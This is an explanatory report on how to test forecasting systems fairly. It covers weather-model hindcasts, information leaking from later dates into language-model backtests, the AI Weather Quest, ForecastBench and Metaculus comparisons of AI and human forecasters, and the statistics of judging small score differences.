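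Evaluators could first test an adviser on reservoirs using less extreme events that do happen. They could ask for the probability that each of many reservoirs will fall below 60%, 40% and 20% of capacity, then check tail calibration at each level. If the adviser is more overconfident at lower levels, its warning about a record low deserves less trust. Good results would be encouraging, but they would not show how well the adviser accounts for causes that matter only in the most extreme cases, such as a dam failure.

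Evaluators can also check calibration across an adviser's warnings about many different unprecedented events. This tests the adviser's general ability to judge such risks, though it can't show that any one warning was right.

A single outcome can sometimes provide strong evidence. Suppose one adviser gives an event a 2% chance of happening in a given year and another gives it 0.1%. A year without the event shifts the odds between them by only about 2%, but the event would shift them by a factor of 20 toward the adviser who said 2%. This calculation works only if evaluators chose the two advisers before the event, because a search through hundreds of AI systems after a disaster will probably find one that predicted it. To judge that system fairly, evaluators would also need its other warnings, including all those about disasters that never happened.

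## Testing a system on past events

An evaluator who can't wait for new outcomes can test a system on past events, a method called hindcasting or backtesting. The main danger is leakage, in which information from after the forecast date enters the test and usually makes the system look better than it is. Leakage is fairly easy to control with a physics-based weather model, harder with a machine-learned one and hardest with a language model.

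### Why seasonal forecasts depend on hindcasts

Every month, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) forecasts the next seven months with SEAS5, a physics-based model of the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice. The center has also run the model for past dates, starting from the first day of every month from 1981 to 2016, with 25 ensemble members each time (Johnson, Stockdale and colleagues, *SEAS5*, 2019).

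The first use of these 432 hindcasts is to correct bias. Over several months a model drifts toward its own version of the climate, and the drift can be larger than the signal forecasters are looking for. Suppose a region's winters average 10°C, the model's hindcasts for those winters average 8°C, and the new forecast is 9°C. The forecast looks cold compared with the observations, but it is 1°C warmer than the model's normal, so the corrected forecast is 11°C. ECMWF's *Seasonal forecasts and the Copernicus Climate Change Service (C3S)* illustrates such a reversal and concludes that a seasonal forecast is not useful without its hindcasts.

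Bias correction can also change which of two models looks better. In *An ensemble of data-driven weather prediction models for operational sub-seasonal forecasting* (2024), a machine-learned ensemble beat ECMWF's raw forecasts, but after bias correction ECMWF's were about 3% better at four weeks.

The second use is to estimate skill by comparing the hindcasts with what happened. The 432 start dates provide only 36 cases for any one season, one per year, but a new system tested only on live forecasts would need 36 years to collect as many.

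### What a fair hindcast requires

The hindcasts have to come from the same model version as the live forecasts. Forecasts issued over many years come from different versions. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that a November 2024 upgrade improved the CRPS of one-day temperature forecasts for northern winters by 11%, so older scores understate the current system's skill. Rerunning decades of forecasts takes a lot of computing, which is one reason ECMWF has upgraded its seasonal model only every four to six years, according to *ECMWF's new long-range forecasting system SEAS5*. Some other centers rerun their hindcasts a few weeks before each live forecast, so they can upgrade more often.

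The system should also start from the kind of information it would have had at the time. SEAS5's hindcasts start from a reanalysis that isn't ready in time for live forecasts, so those start from ECMWF's operational analysis. ECMWF warns that the correction becomes invalid if the two are inconsistent. The problem is worst for soil moisture and snow, which can influence the weather for months, so SEAS5 keeps their live values close to the range seen in the hindcast years. *Implementation of SEAS6* (Stockdale, 2026) explains that SEAS5's successor will use one system to prepare the land conditions for both hindcasts and live forecasts.

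Finally, evaluators have to hold out whole periods. The weather on 10 January resembles the weather on 9 and 11 January, so a model trained on those two days has been trained on data almost the same as the test case. When Johnson and colleagues correct bias, they calculate the correction for each year from the other years. If a model's errors vary independently from year to year around a constant bias, including the test year in a 24-year correction would make the measured squared error about 8% too small on average. Leaving it out would make it about 0.2% too large, which is much safer than overstating the model's accuracy.

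This procedure still uses some later information, because the correction for 1990 draws on years after 1990. That does little harm if the bias is stable, but it may not be stable in a warming climate. ECMWF uses only 1993 to 2016 to define "normal" for SEAS5, to limit the influence of the long-term trend. For SEAS6 it plans to use 1993 to 2025, and to estimate skill from another set of hindcasts going back to 1961. More years give a more precise estimate, but skill can change over time, as Wegmann and Brönnimann (2026) point out in *The road to 500 years of multi-member, seasonal climate hindcasts*, so an average over 65 years may not describe the next ten.

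### When the model has learned from the test years

A physics-based model contains little information about any particular winter, apart from what its developers learned while tuning it. When the model is tested on the winter of 2010, nearly all the information specific to that winter comes from the starting conditions, which a weather center can control. A machine-learned model, however, may have been trained on data from that winter.

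In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025) tested seasonal forecasts from GenCast, an AI ensemble that Google had designed to forecast days ahead. They started GenCast on 1 November of each year from 2004 to 2024 and ran it to the end of February. Its training data extended through 2018, so 15 of the 21 starts fell inside the training period.

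Antonio and colleagues argue that these years still count as out of sample because GenCast was trained to predict the next 12 hours, and a forecast that runs for months gives it inputs that weren't in its training data. This is a good reply to the worry that the model memorized whole seasons. But GenCast may still have a subtler advantage, because it learned how the atmosphere responded to the sea temperatures of those same winters. The study's two detailed examples, a strong La Niña and a strong El Niño, both come from the training period. Comparing skill on winters inside and outside the training period would be a natural check, but the six winters outside it are too few to show much.

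The experiment had two smaller leaks. Its main version defined normal sea temperatures as the average from 1979 to 2018, so even the 2004 forecast used data from later years. And ERA5 supplied both GenCast's training data and the observations used to check its forecasts, so any bias that GenCast copied from ERA5 didn't count as an error.

The test covered only 21 winters, which limits the conclusions. GenCast's forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European winters, had a correlation of 0.37 with the observed values, compared with 0.25 for SEAS5, but the 95% confidence interval around 0.37 runs from about −0.1 to 0.7.

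Repeated testing on the same years can make even a properly held-out period a less reliable test. If developers tried 20 unrelated models with no skill on those 21 winters, the best would, on average, have a correlation of about 0.4 by luck. The effect would be smaller for versions of a single model, because they resemble each other, but it is hard to measure unless developers report how many versions they tried. Antonio and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing a model that its developers had built for another purpose.

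*ACE* (2023), which introduced an emulator for climate simulation, notes that reanalysis covers only the recent past and that models trained on it may be unreliable in future climates. Its developers instead trained the emulator on ten ten-year simulations from a physics-based model and kept an eleventh for validation. Developers can simulate as many held-out years as their computing power allows, but they can't use them to test how well the emulator matches the real atmosphere.

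### How answers leak into tests of language models

The answer to a question about a past event may appear in a language model's training text, or the model's search tool may find it. Paleka and colleagues point out that the answer can also leak through the fact that the question can already be scored. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and an evaluator reuses the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if the answer was no. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can infer this without knowing anything about her health.

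Paleka and colleagues found this kind of logical leakage in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. If a system averages a Brier score of 0.20 on the other questions, answering a leaked 10% perfectly would lower its overall average to 0.18. This small gain could change the order of closely matched systems. Evaluators can prevent the leakage by using only questions that would be resolved by the date of the test whatever the outcome.

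Questions written afterwards from news reports can also leak their answers, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On one dataset of this kind, simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly by using such clues.

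Search tools leak later information more directly. Evaluators often limit a search engine to pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using a language model to judge about 73,000 pages.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
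| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some publishers had updated an old page without changing its date. Others showed recent headlines beside an old article, as on a 2016 page about North Korean missiles that displayed news of a launch in December 2023. A page can also leak information by leaving an event out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was none by 2024. Leaks were more common for older cutoffs, probably because publishers had had longer to update the pages. About 46% of the pages Google returned for cutoffs in 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for cutoffs in 2025.

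To measure how leakage affects scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that gave major clues or the answer. This difference probably overstates the gain from leakage in a typical backtest, because all 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model didn't have to find that page among dozens of clean ones.

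Stronger filters help. For his tests on ForecastBench, Kevin Murphy used a date filter, date limits on data tools, a block on web pages likely to contain the answer, and a second language model that removed suspicious results. A third model then flagged only 1.5% of the remaining results. But the forecaster read many results for each question, and it received at least one flagged result on 14 of the 76 questions for which it used web search (18%).

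Date limits on data tools don't help if someone has since revised the data. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

Even a search that returns only old pages can rank them using later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, a page about the Electoral College ranked highly, though the date became closely associated with US politics only in January 2021. They suggest ranking pages by simple word counts or with older models, though this makes the search results worse.

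Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but some of the data may be more recent. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and place. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. It is safer to test only on events after the model's release date, provided that the developer doesn't later add news to the model's standing instructions.

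### Measuring leakage and correcting for it

The usual test for leakage in training compares a model's scores on questions that settled before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this test can mislead. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the training data shouldn't have contained any answers. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, and it becomes less useful for predicting events further in the future. They prove that this legitimate advantage can't be distinguished from leakage using forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions there are.

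Separating the effect of leakage from the effects of time and question difficulty takes outside information. One method looks for a sudden jump in errors at the training cutoff, assuming that a model's general knowledge becomes outdated gradually, whereas memorized answers stop at the cutoff. The other compares the model with a second one that can't have seen any of the answers. Suppose the first model's Brier score is 0.14 before its cutoff and 0.20 afterwards, while the second scores 0.18 and 0.21 on the same questions. The second model's change of 0.03 estimates the effect of time and question difficulty. Leakage then accounts for the other 0.03 of the first model's change, and its adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.17.

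The accuracy of the adjustment depends on how well the two models are matched. For one target model, the estimated leakage was not statistically significant with a carefully matched comparison model, but it rose to 0.055 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Partial memory can produce most of the benefit of full memory. Suppose leakage moves an honest forecast a fraction w of the way toward the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so if the honest Brier score on that question is b, leakage improves it by

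b − (1 − w)²b = b·w(2 − w).

If an honest forecaster gives 40% to an event that then happens, the Brier score is 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. Leakage matters most for surprising outcomes, because the honest forecast's score is higher for those.

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a language model on the same text, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecast questions and the other's omitted them. With one document per question, the first copy's Brier score was about 0.01 better than the second's, and with 64 documents it was 0.063 better. The jump method detected the leak but estimated its effect at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. One reason is that most of the planted outcomes were "no," so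 the model learned to lean toward "no" in general, which hurt its later forecasts. A jump is therefore good evidence of a leak, but using its size to correct a score can introduce a large error.

In tests on real models, Zhang and Stadie found the clearest sign of leakage in GPT-5.5, a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). They compared the model with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. However, only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and there was no significant jump when they compared GPT-5.5 with models from other developers. Most of the other tests also showed no significant leakage, but those tests could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, and many competing systems differ by less than that.

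### HINDCAST and a filter that used the outcomes

Since a live website can change, another solution is to search a frozen copy. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (*HINDCAST*, 2026) built one from 18.3 million posts and comments on 20 Reddit forums, dated January 2024 to January 2026. They took settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket and let language models search only for posts written before each forecast date. The test covered 216 markets and nine models that, according to Ye and colleagues, predate the test period. Each model forecast every market five times without the archive and five times with it.

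| Model | Brier score without archive | Brier score with archive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.281 | 0.242 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.297 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |

The archive improved the scores of eight of the nine models. The models are small by 2026 standards, and without the archive five of them scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

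The benefit of searching also depended on the topic. Searching corrected more wrong predictions than it caused on sports, awards and commodity prices, where people discuss relevant facts in advance. It did the most harm on entertainment, where nearly all the markets were about whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't reach the top, but the models found fans' enthusiastic posts and counted them as evidence.

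The way Ye and colleagues chose the markets makes the overall improvement hard to interpret. They reasonably wanted questions that Reddit users had discussed beforehand, but their automated filter had access to the outcomes. It graded how strongly the earlier discussion supported the side that turned out to be right, and they kept only markets graded "strong".

Suppose the answer favored in discussion is right in 60 of 100 markets, and a model always gives that answer 80%. Its Brier score over all 100 markets is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. If the evaluator keeps only the 60 markets where the favored answer was right, the score improves to 0.04. The model has seen no information from the future, but the evaluator has used the outcomes to choose which forecasts to score. Evaluators make the same mistake when they judge forecasters only on disasters that happened.

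The real filter was less extreme, since it let through misleading posts about songs. It still biases the results in favor of searching, by an unknown amount. The evidence that searching can do harm is stronger than the evidence that it helps overall, because the harm appeared even though the filter tended to remove cases where searching did harm.

Ye and colleagues also used the outcomes to balance the sample. In the original pool, 83% of markets settled as "no," compared with 51% in the final set. A forecaster who knew only the original frequency of "yes" and always said 17% would score 0.14 on the pool and 0.35 on the balanced set. Balancing stops a constant "no" from looking skillful, but it also penalizes a model whose forecasts reflect how rarely such events happen.

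A safer filter would use only information available on the forecast date, such as the number of earlier posts on the subject, whichever side they supported. The evaluator could then apply the same filter to new questions, so the hindcast score would measure how well the system does on the kind of questions people would use it for.

### Ten-year forecasts

HINDCAST's forecasts were mostly short-range, with a median of 23 days between the forecast date and the market's close. At that range, an evaluator can find enough questions that settled after a recent model's training ended. An evaluator can't do the same with ten-year questions, because in December 2026 any ten-year forecast with a known outcome has to date from 2016 or earlier, and today's language models have learned from text about the years since.

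Some developers have trained models only on text from before a chosen date. An extreme example is Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930. Hardly any later event could leak into its forecasts, but Murphy considers it too weak at reasoning and using tools to forecast reliably. Models with later cutoffs have more text to learn from, but they still lack everything written since. Such a model would also be hard to use as the clean comparison for adjusting a modern system's score. Zhang and Stadie reject that approach because a model old enough to be clean would be too outdated to stand in for the one under test.

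Suppose the water authority's supplier trained a second adviser by the same method on text from before 2016, gave it only documents from that time, and asked it about hundreds of reservoirs. Poor results would be a useful warning, and good results would support the method. But the current adviser's training data includes ten more years of droughts, demand figures and climate research, so its answers might be better or worse than the second adviser's. ECMWF can start its current seasonal model from the conditions of 1981 because the physical equations don't contain a record of what happened next. A clean ten-year hindcast of a language model needs a system with no information from the last ten years, which would be a different system from the one the authority would use.

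## Recording forecasts in advance and scoring them as outcomes arrive

The strongest test of a forecaster is to record its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The answers can't yet appear in training text or on web pages, and nobody can choose questions based on the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites leaked answers as a reason to distrust tests on past events (hindcasts) in which language models appear to beat superforecasters, people selected for their exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

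Even a careful hindcast can give a system information from after the period it is forecasting. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) describe ECMWF's first machine-learned model designed for forecasts several weeks ahead in *AIFS-SUBS*. They trained it on data from 1979 to 2024 but held out 2007 to 2011 for testing. The model had still learned about the climate from years after the test period, which no forecaster could have done in 2007. Schloer and colleagues therefore also entered a version of the model in a live competition.

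A genuine time stamp doesn't show whether an adviser made other forecasts and hid them. An adviser could privately record ten forecasts for the reservoir, from 5% to 95%, and reveal only the one that turns out best. The revealed forecast would be worthless as evidence. An outside registry should therefore receive every forecast before the outcome, along with the exact question and the version of the system. A developer that wants to keep forecasts secret for a while can deposit a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes the text. The registry still has to know how many forecasts the developer deposited for each question.

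### The AI Weather Quest

In August 2025, ECMWF began scoring live entries in the AI Weather Quest, an open competition for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts* sets out the rules. Every Thursday, teams forecast the average temperature, average pressure and total rainfall for two later weeks: days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32, counting that Thursday as day 1. For each point on a global grid, they give the probability that the value will fall in each of five ranges, each of which held a fifth of past values. They have until Sunday to upload but may only use data up to the start of Thursday. ECMWF publishes the scores on day 37.

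Each team can enter up to three models and should change them as little as possible within a 13-week period. To appear in the ranking for a whole period, a model has to forecast every week, so a team can't skip weeks that look difficult. Only 13 of 60 models did this for all three variables in the first period, and 18 of 66 in the second (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026, *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*).

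The competition uses the ranked probability skill score (RPSS). Let Yₖ be the forecast probability that the outcome falls in range k or a lower one, and let Oₖ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Then

RPS = Σ (Yₖ − Oₖ)²,

RPSS = 1 − (total RPS of the forecasts) / (total RPS of climatology).

The RPS adds up the squared errors in the forecast probabilities that the outcome will be in the lowest range, in the lowest two, and so on, so it penalizes a near miss less than a bad one. The reference forecast, climatology, always gives each range 20%. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains that the totals cover all weeks and places, with each place weighted by area.

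Suppose a team expects a warm week and gives the five ranges 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, from coldest to warmest.

| Observed temperature | RPS of the team | RPS of climatology |
|---|---|---|
| Coldest range | 1.77 | 1.20 |
| Second coldest | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Second warmest | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Warmest range | 0.77 | 1.20 |

If those probabilities are correct, the team's expected RPS is 0.735 and climatology's is 0.80, which gives a skill of 0.08. Even a team that could justify shifting the odds this far everywhere, every week, would score only 0.08.

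Scores in the competition are about that size. At ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026), one of the leading teams compared its model, LPM, with ECMWF's physics-based system for December 2025 to February 2026:

| Variable | LPM, week 3 | ECMWF, week 3 | LPM, week 4 | ECMWF, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

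LPM involves no training. It blends two ways of turning ECMWF's forecasts into probabilities, and corrects the temperature and pressure forecasts for their average error over the past few weeks.

### What the first year showed

Climatology is a hard reference to beat at this range. When the competition started, only two of six physics-based systems had consistently beaten it over the previous year (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Weather Quest*). Five models beat it at both lead times in the first competitive period, from September to November 2025, and seven did in the second (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026, progress report in *The AI Weather Quest*).

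MicroDuet, from a team led by Microsoft researchers, ranked first overall in both periods. It applies machine-learned corrections to ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, a method described in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026). In the first period, it ranked first for every variable and lead time, while the rainfall forecasts of all six physics-based systems did worse than climatology. Even with dozens of models competing, leading both periods is unlikely to be luck.

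Models that learned only from past data did less well. Talib and colleagues found that, over the two periods, MicroDuet significantly beat ECMWF's physics-based system on all variables, but the best model trained only on past data did so only on rainfall. Schloer and colleagues' entry, another model of this kind, roughly matched the physics-based system over 29 weeks, which they caution is a short test.

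The number of models that beat climatology kept rising during the year, and Talib and colleagues suggested that teams were improving their systems. In August 2026, a member of the competition's advisory board asked whether new entrants could explain the rise instead. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports that the number of skillful models among long-standing entrants had stayed fairly stable, so most of the growth came from new models. Skill was also unusually high during an El Niño–Southern Oscillation event, when sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific make weather in many regions easier to predict. A rising number of skillful models is therefore weak evidence that any particular system is getting better.

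The choice of observations may also affect the ranking. ECMWF scores the entries against the first release of ERA5, which it produces, and Talib and colleagues acknowledge that this may favor systems that resemble ECMWF's own. MicroDuet and LPM both start from ECMWF forecasts. The competition also compares entries with other datasets, but those comparisons don't count toward the ranking.

### How ForecastBench compares people and language models

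ForecastBench is a similar live test for language-model forecasters. Each round has 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and conflict records, and 250 market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Some questions require forecasts as far as ten years ahead.

Systems join at different times and answer different questions, so the organizers subtract each question's difficulty from the system's Brier score. For dataset questions, they estimate the difficulty from the scores of all the forecasters who answered. For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose the price implies an 80% chance and a system forecasts 90%. If the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.04 and the system's is 0.01, so the system's adjusted score is −0.03.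 If the event doesn't happen, the system's adjusted score is 0.81 − 0.64 = +0.17.

The published index converts the average adjusted score A to a scale on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C)),

where C is the average difficulty of the market questions. C changes as questions settle, so the index can change when the forecasts don't. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, shows that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. Their adjusted score had stayed at −0.017 throughout.

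A new system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because early rankings are unstable. Even then, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions are likely to stay there as more questions settle. A preliminary leaderboard typically shows results after about ten days but covers only dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard. By mid-April, three of the four had fallen below them, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out.

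### The July 2026 finding of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives one-sided p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data don't rule out equal accuracy.

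The results don't establish that Cassi and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a small sample can produce a high p-value even when there is a real difference. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled by August. Cassi's adjusted score on market questions was −0.022, better than the superforecasters' −0.017 (lower is better), but the 95% interval for the superforecasters ran from −0.035 to −0.002, which includes Cassi's score. The institute concluded that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

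The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024. The institute planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026, which would allow a more direct comparison once enough questions have resolved.

### Disputes over the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to comparing new AI systems with a two-year-old human record. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, with little chance to update, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The institute had listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats. The institute's adjustment for question difficulty is a reasonable way to compare forecasts from the two periods, but for market questions it assumes that prices were about as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. Dominus checked whether the human forecasters had received an unusually favorable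 mix of market questions and found that correcting for this would change their score by only 0.0006.

The comparison may also be unfair to AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. This is less of a problem for Cassi, which combines several models.

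Another difficulty is that when many entrants are tested, some can appear to beat the market by chance. Dominus tested 527 entrants against the market price on the due date. Only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat it at the usual 5% significance level. About 90 entrants had scores that were not clearly worse than the market's, and if none of them had a real advantage, about two would still have passed the test by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, no entrant was significantly better than the market, and 442 were significantly worse.

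Dominus argues that the two uncorrected results still deserve attention because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters beforehand. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi, which attracted attention because it already had a high score on many of the same questions. Testing Cassi only on questions that settled after the July announcement would avoid this problem.

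The figure of 442 should also be interpreted with care, because entrants saw a market price from ten days before the due date, which was less accurate than the price used in the test (a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.077). A system that copied the price it was given would therefore appear slightly worse than the market.

Copying market prices is the most serious objection for anyone who wants to use these systems where no market exists. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus also analyzed 30 paired runs in which the organizers gave their own baseline models the same questions with and without the price. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

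But superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. The difficulty adjustment gives no credit for matching the market, so a system that scores well above 70.9 has probably improved on the market price. A high correlation doesn't prove copying, because two good forecasters will often agree. The results without a price are more relevant to the water authority, since its reservoir is unlikely to have a liquid market.

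### Metaculus's contests with current human forecasters

Metaculus recruits ten professional forecasters for each contest, so it doesn't have to compare AI systems ("bots") with an old record of human forecasts. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus picked the ten best bots using questions that only bots answered. It then compared those bots' median forecast with the professionals' median on 99 other questions (for numerical questions, it averaged the forecast distributions instead). Because the selection and the test used different questions, luck in the selection gave a bot no advantage in the test.

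The score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores on yes-or-no questions, and it is negative when the professionals did better. For example, the score would be −20 if the professionals gave 70% to an outcome that happened and the bots gave it 57%. It would be −1.25 if the bots gave it 69%.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
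| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval follows from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The results match ForecastBench's finding that the best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters, but they don't show which group is ahead. They come from people and bots answering the same questions at about the same time.

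In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the averages were close. Nine of the ten professionals also ranked above every individual bot in spring, but by summer four did. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place in a separate Metaculus tournament on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that builds such bots.

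### Testing whether a difference is real

When two systems answer the same questions, the evaluator should subtract one score from the other on each question before averaging. Some questions surprise everyone, and subtraction removes much of that shared variation. If the differences have a standard deviation s over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of s/√n. It reaches the two-sided 5% threshold when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which requires

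n = (1.96 s / average difference)².

If the per-question differences in Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.15, an observed average difference of 0.01 is statistically significant at the 5% level with (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)², or about 860, questions. But if the true difference is 0.01, the observed difference will fall below 0.01 by chance in about half of tests this size. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 takes about 1,760 questions.

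The number of questions needed is much lower when both systems answer the same ones. Suppose each system's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.82. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 0.15, as above. If the systems answered separate sets, each would need about 4,800 questions to reach the threshold.

The adjusted market scores of Cassi and the superforecasters differ by about 0.005. With the same standard deviation of 0.15, even a paired test would need about 3,900 questions to show that this gap isn't luck, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have settled. In Metaculus's spring contest, the confidence interval implies that confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take about 800 questions, and the contest had 99.

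All of these figures assume that the questions are independent. If 860 questions come in groups of ten about the same event, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only about as much information as 230 independent questions. An evaluator can account for this with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. A computer draws groups at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original sample, then recalculates the average difference. After it has done this thousands of times, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. For a series of weekly forecasts, the groups are blocks of consecutive weeks, and the method is called a block bootstrap.

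The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed another test in 1995. It suits forecasts issued at regular intervals whose periods overlap, so that a single surprise affects several of them. If each forecast looks h steps ahead, the test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √[(s²/n)(1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₕ₋₁))],

where d̄ is the average score difference and rₖ is the correlation between differences k steps apart. Values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level in large samples. If r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 0.25, for forecasts three steps ahead, the bracket equals 2.5, and the evaluator needs about 2,150 forecasts instead of 860.

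Errors can also persist from one forecast to the next when the forecast periods don't overlap. Talib and colleagues used a paired test on the weekly scores in the AI Weather Quest, and Schloer and colleagues resampled individual forecast cases. Both methods treat the cases as independent, which could overstate the evidence if a system does well for months at a time because of a lasting pattern such as El Niño.

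For ten-year forecasts issued once a year, the Diebold–Mariano formula requires estimating nine correlations. Thirty years of outcomes contain only three non-overlapping decades, so those estimates would be very unreliable, and no choice of test can solve this problem.

### Questions that settle early

Scoring slow questions as they settle makes calibrated forecasts look wrong, and it can also rank a worse forecaster above a better one. In the earlier example of 100 ten-year questions, each with a true chance of 30%, only about six have settled after two years, all as "yes." On those six, a forecaster who said 60% for every question scores better than one who said 30%.

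| Forecast | Brier score after 2 years | Brier score after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 60% on every question | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The alarmist scores far better after two years but clearly worse after ten. If the questions were about whether something would last the full decade, the early answers would all be "no," and the bias would favor forecasters who gave low probabilities.

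Evaluators can prevent this by scoring each question only after its deadline, even if the answer arrives earlier. ForecastBench also collects separate forecasts for up to eight future dates on each dataset question, so the first scores arrive soon.

In April 2026, Good Judgment noted that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had settled, and that these were mostly dataset questions with short horizons. A system's place on the leaderboard therefore shows mainly how well it forecasts the near future. Researchers will eventually be able to use ForecastBench to compare each system's accuracy directly at a week, a year and a decade, but the first ten-year answers won't arrive before 2034.

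### What long forecast records show

Climate scientists have some of the longest records of forecasts. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed.

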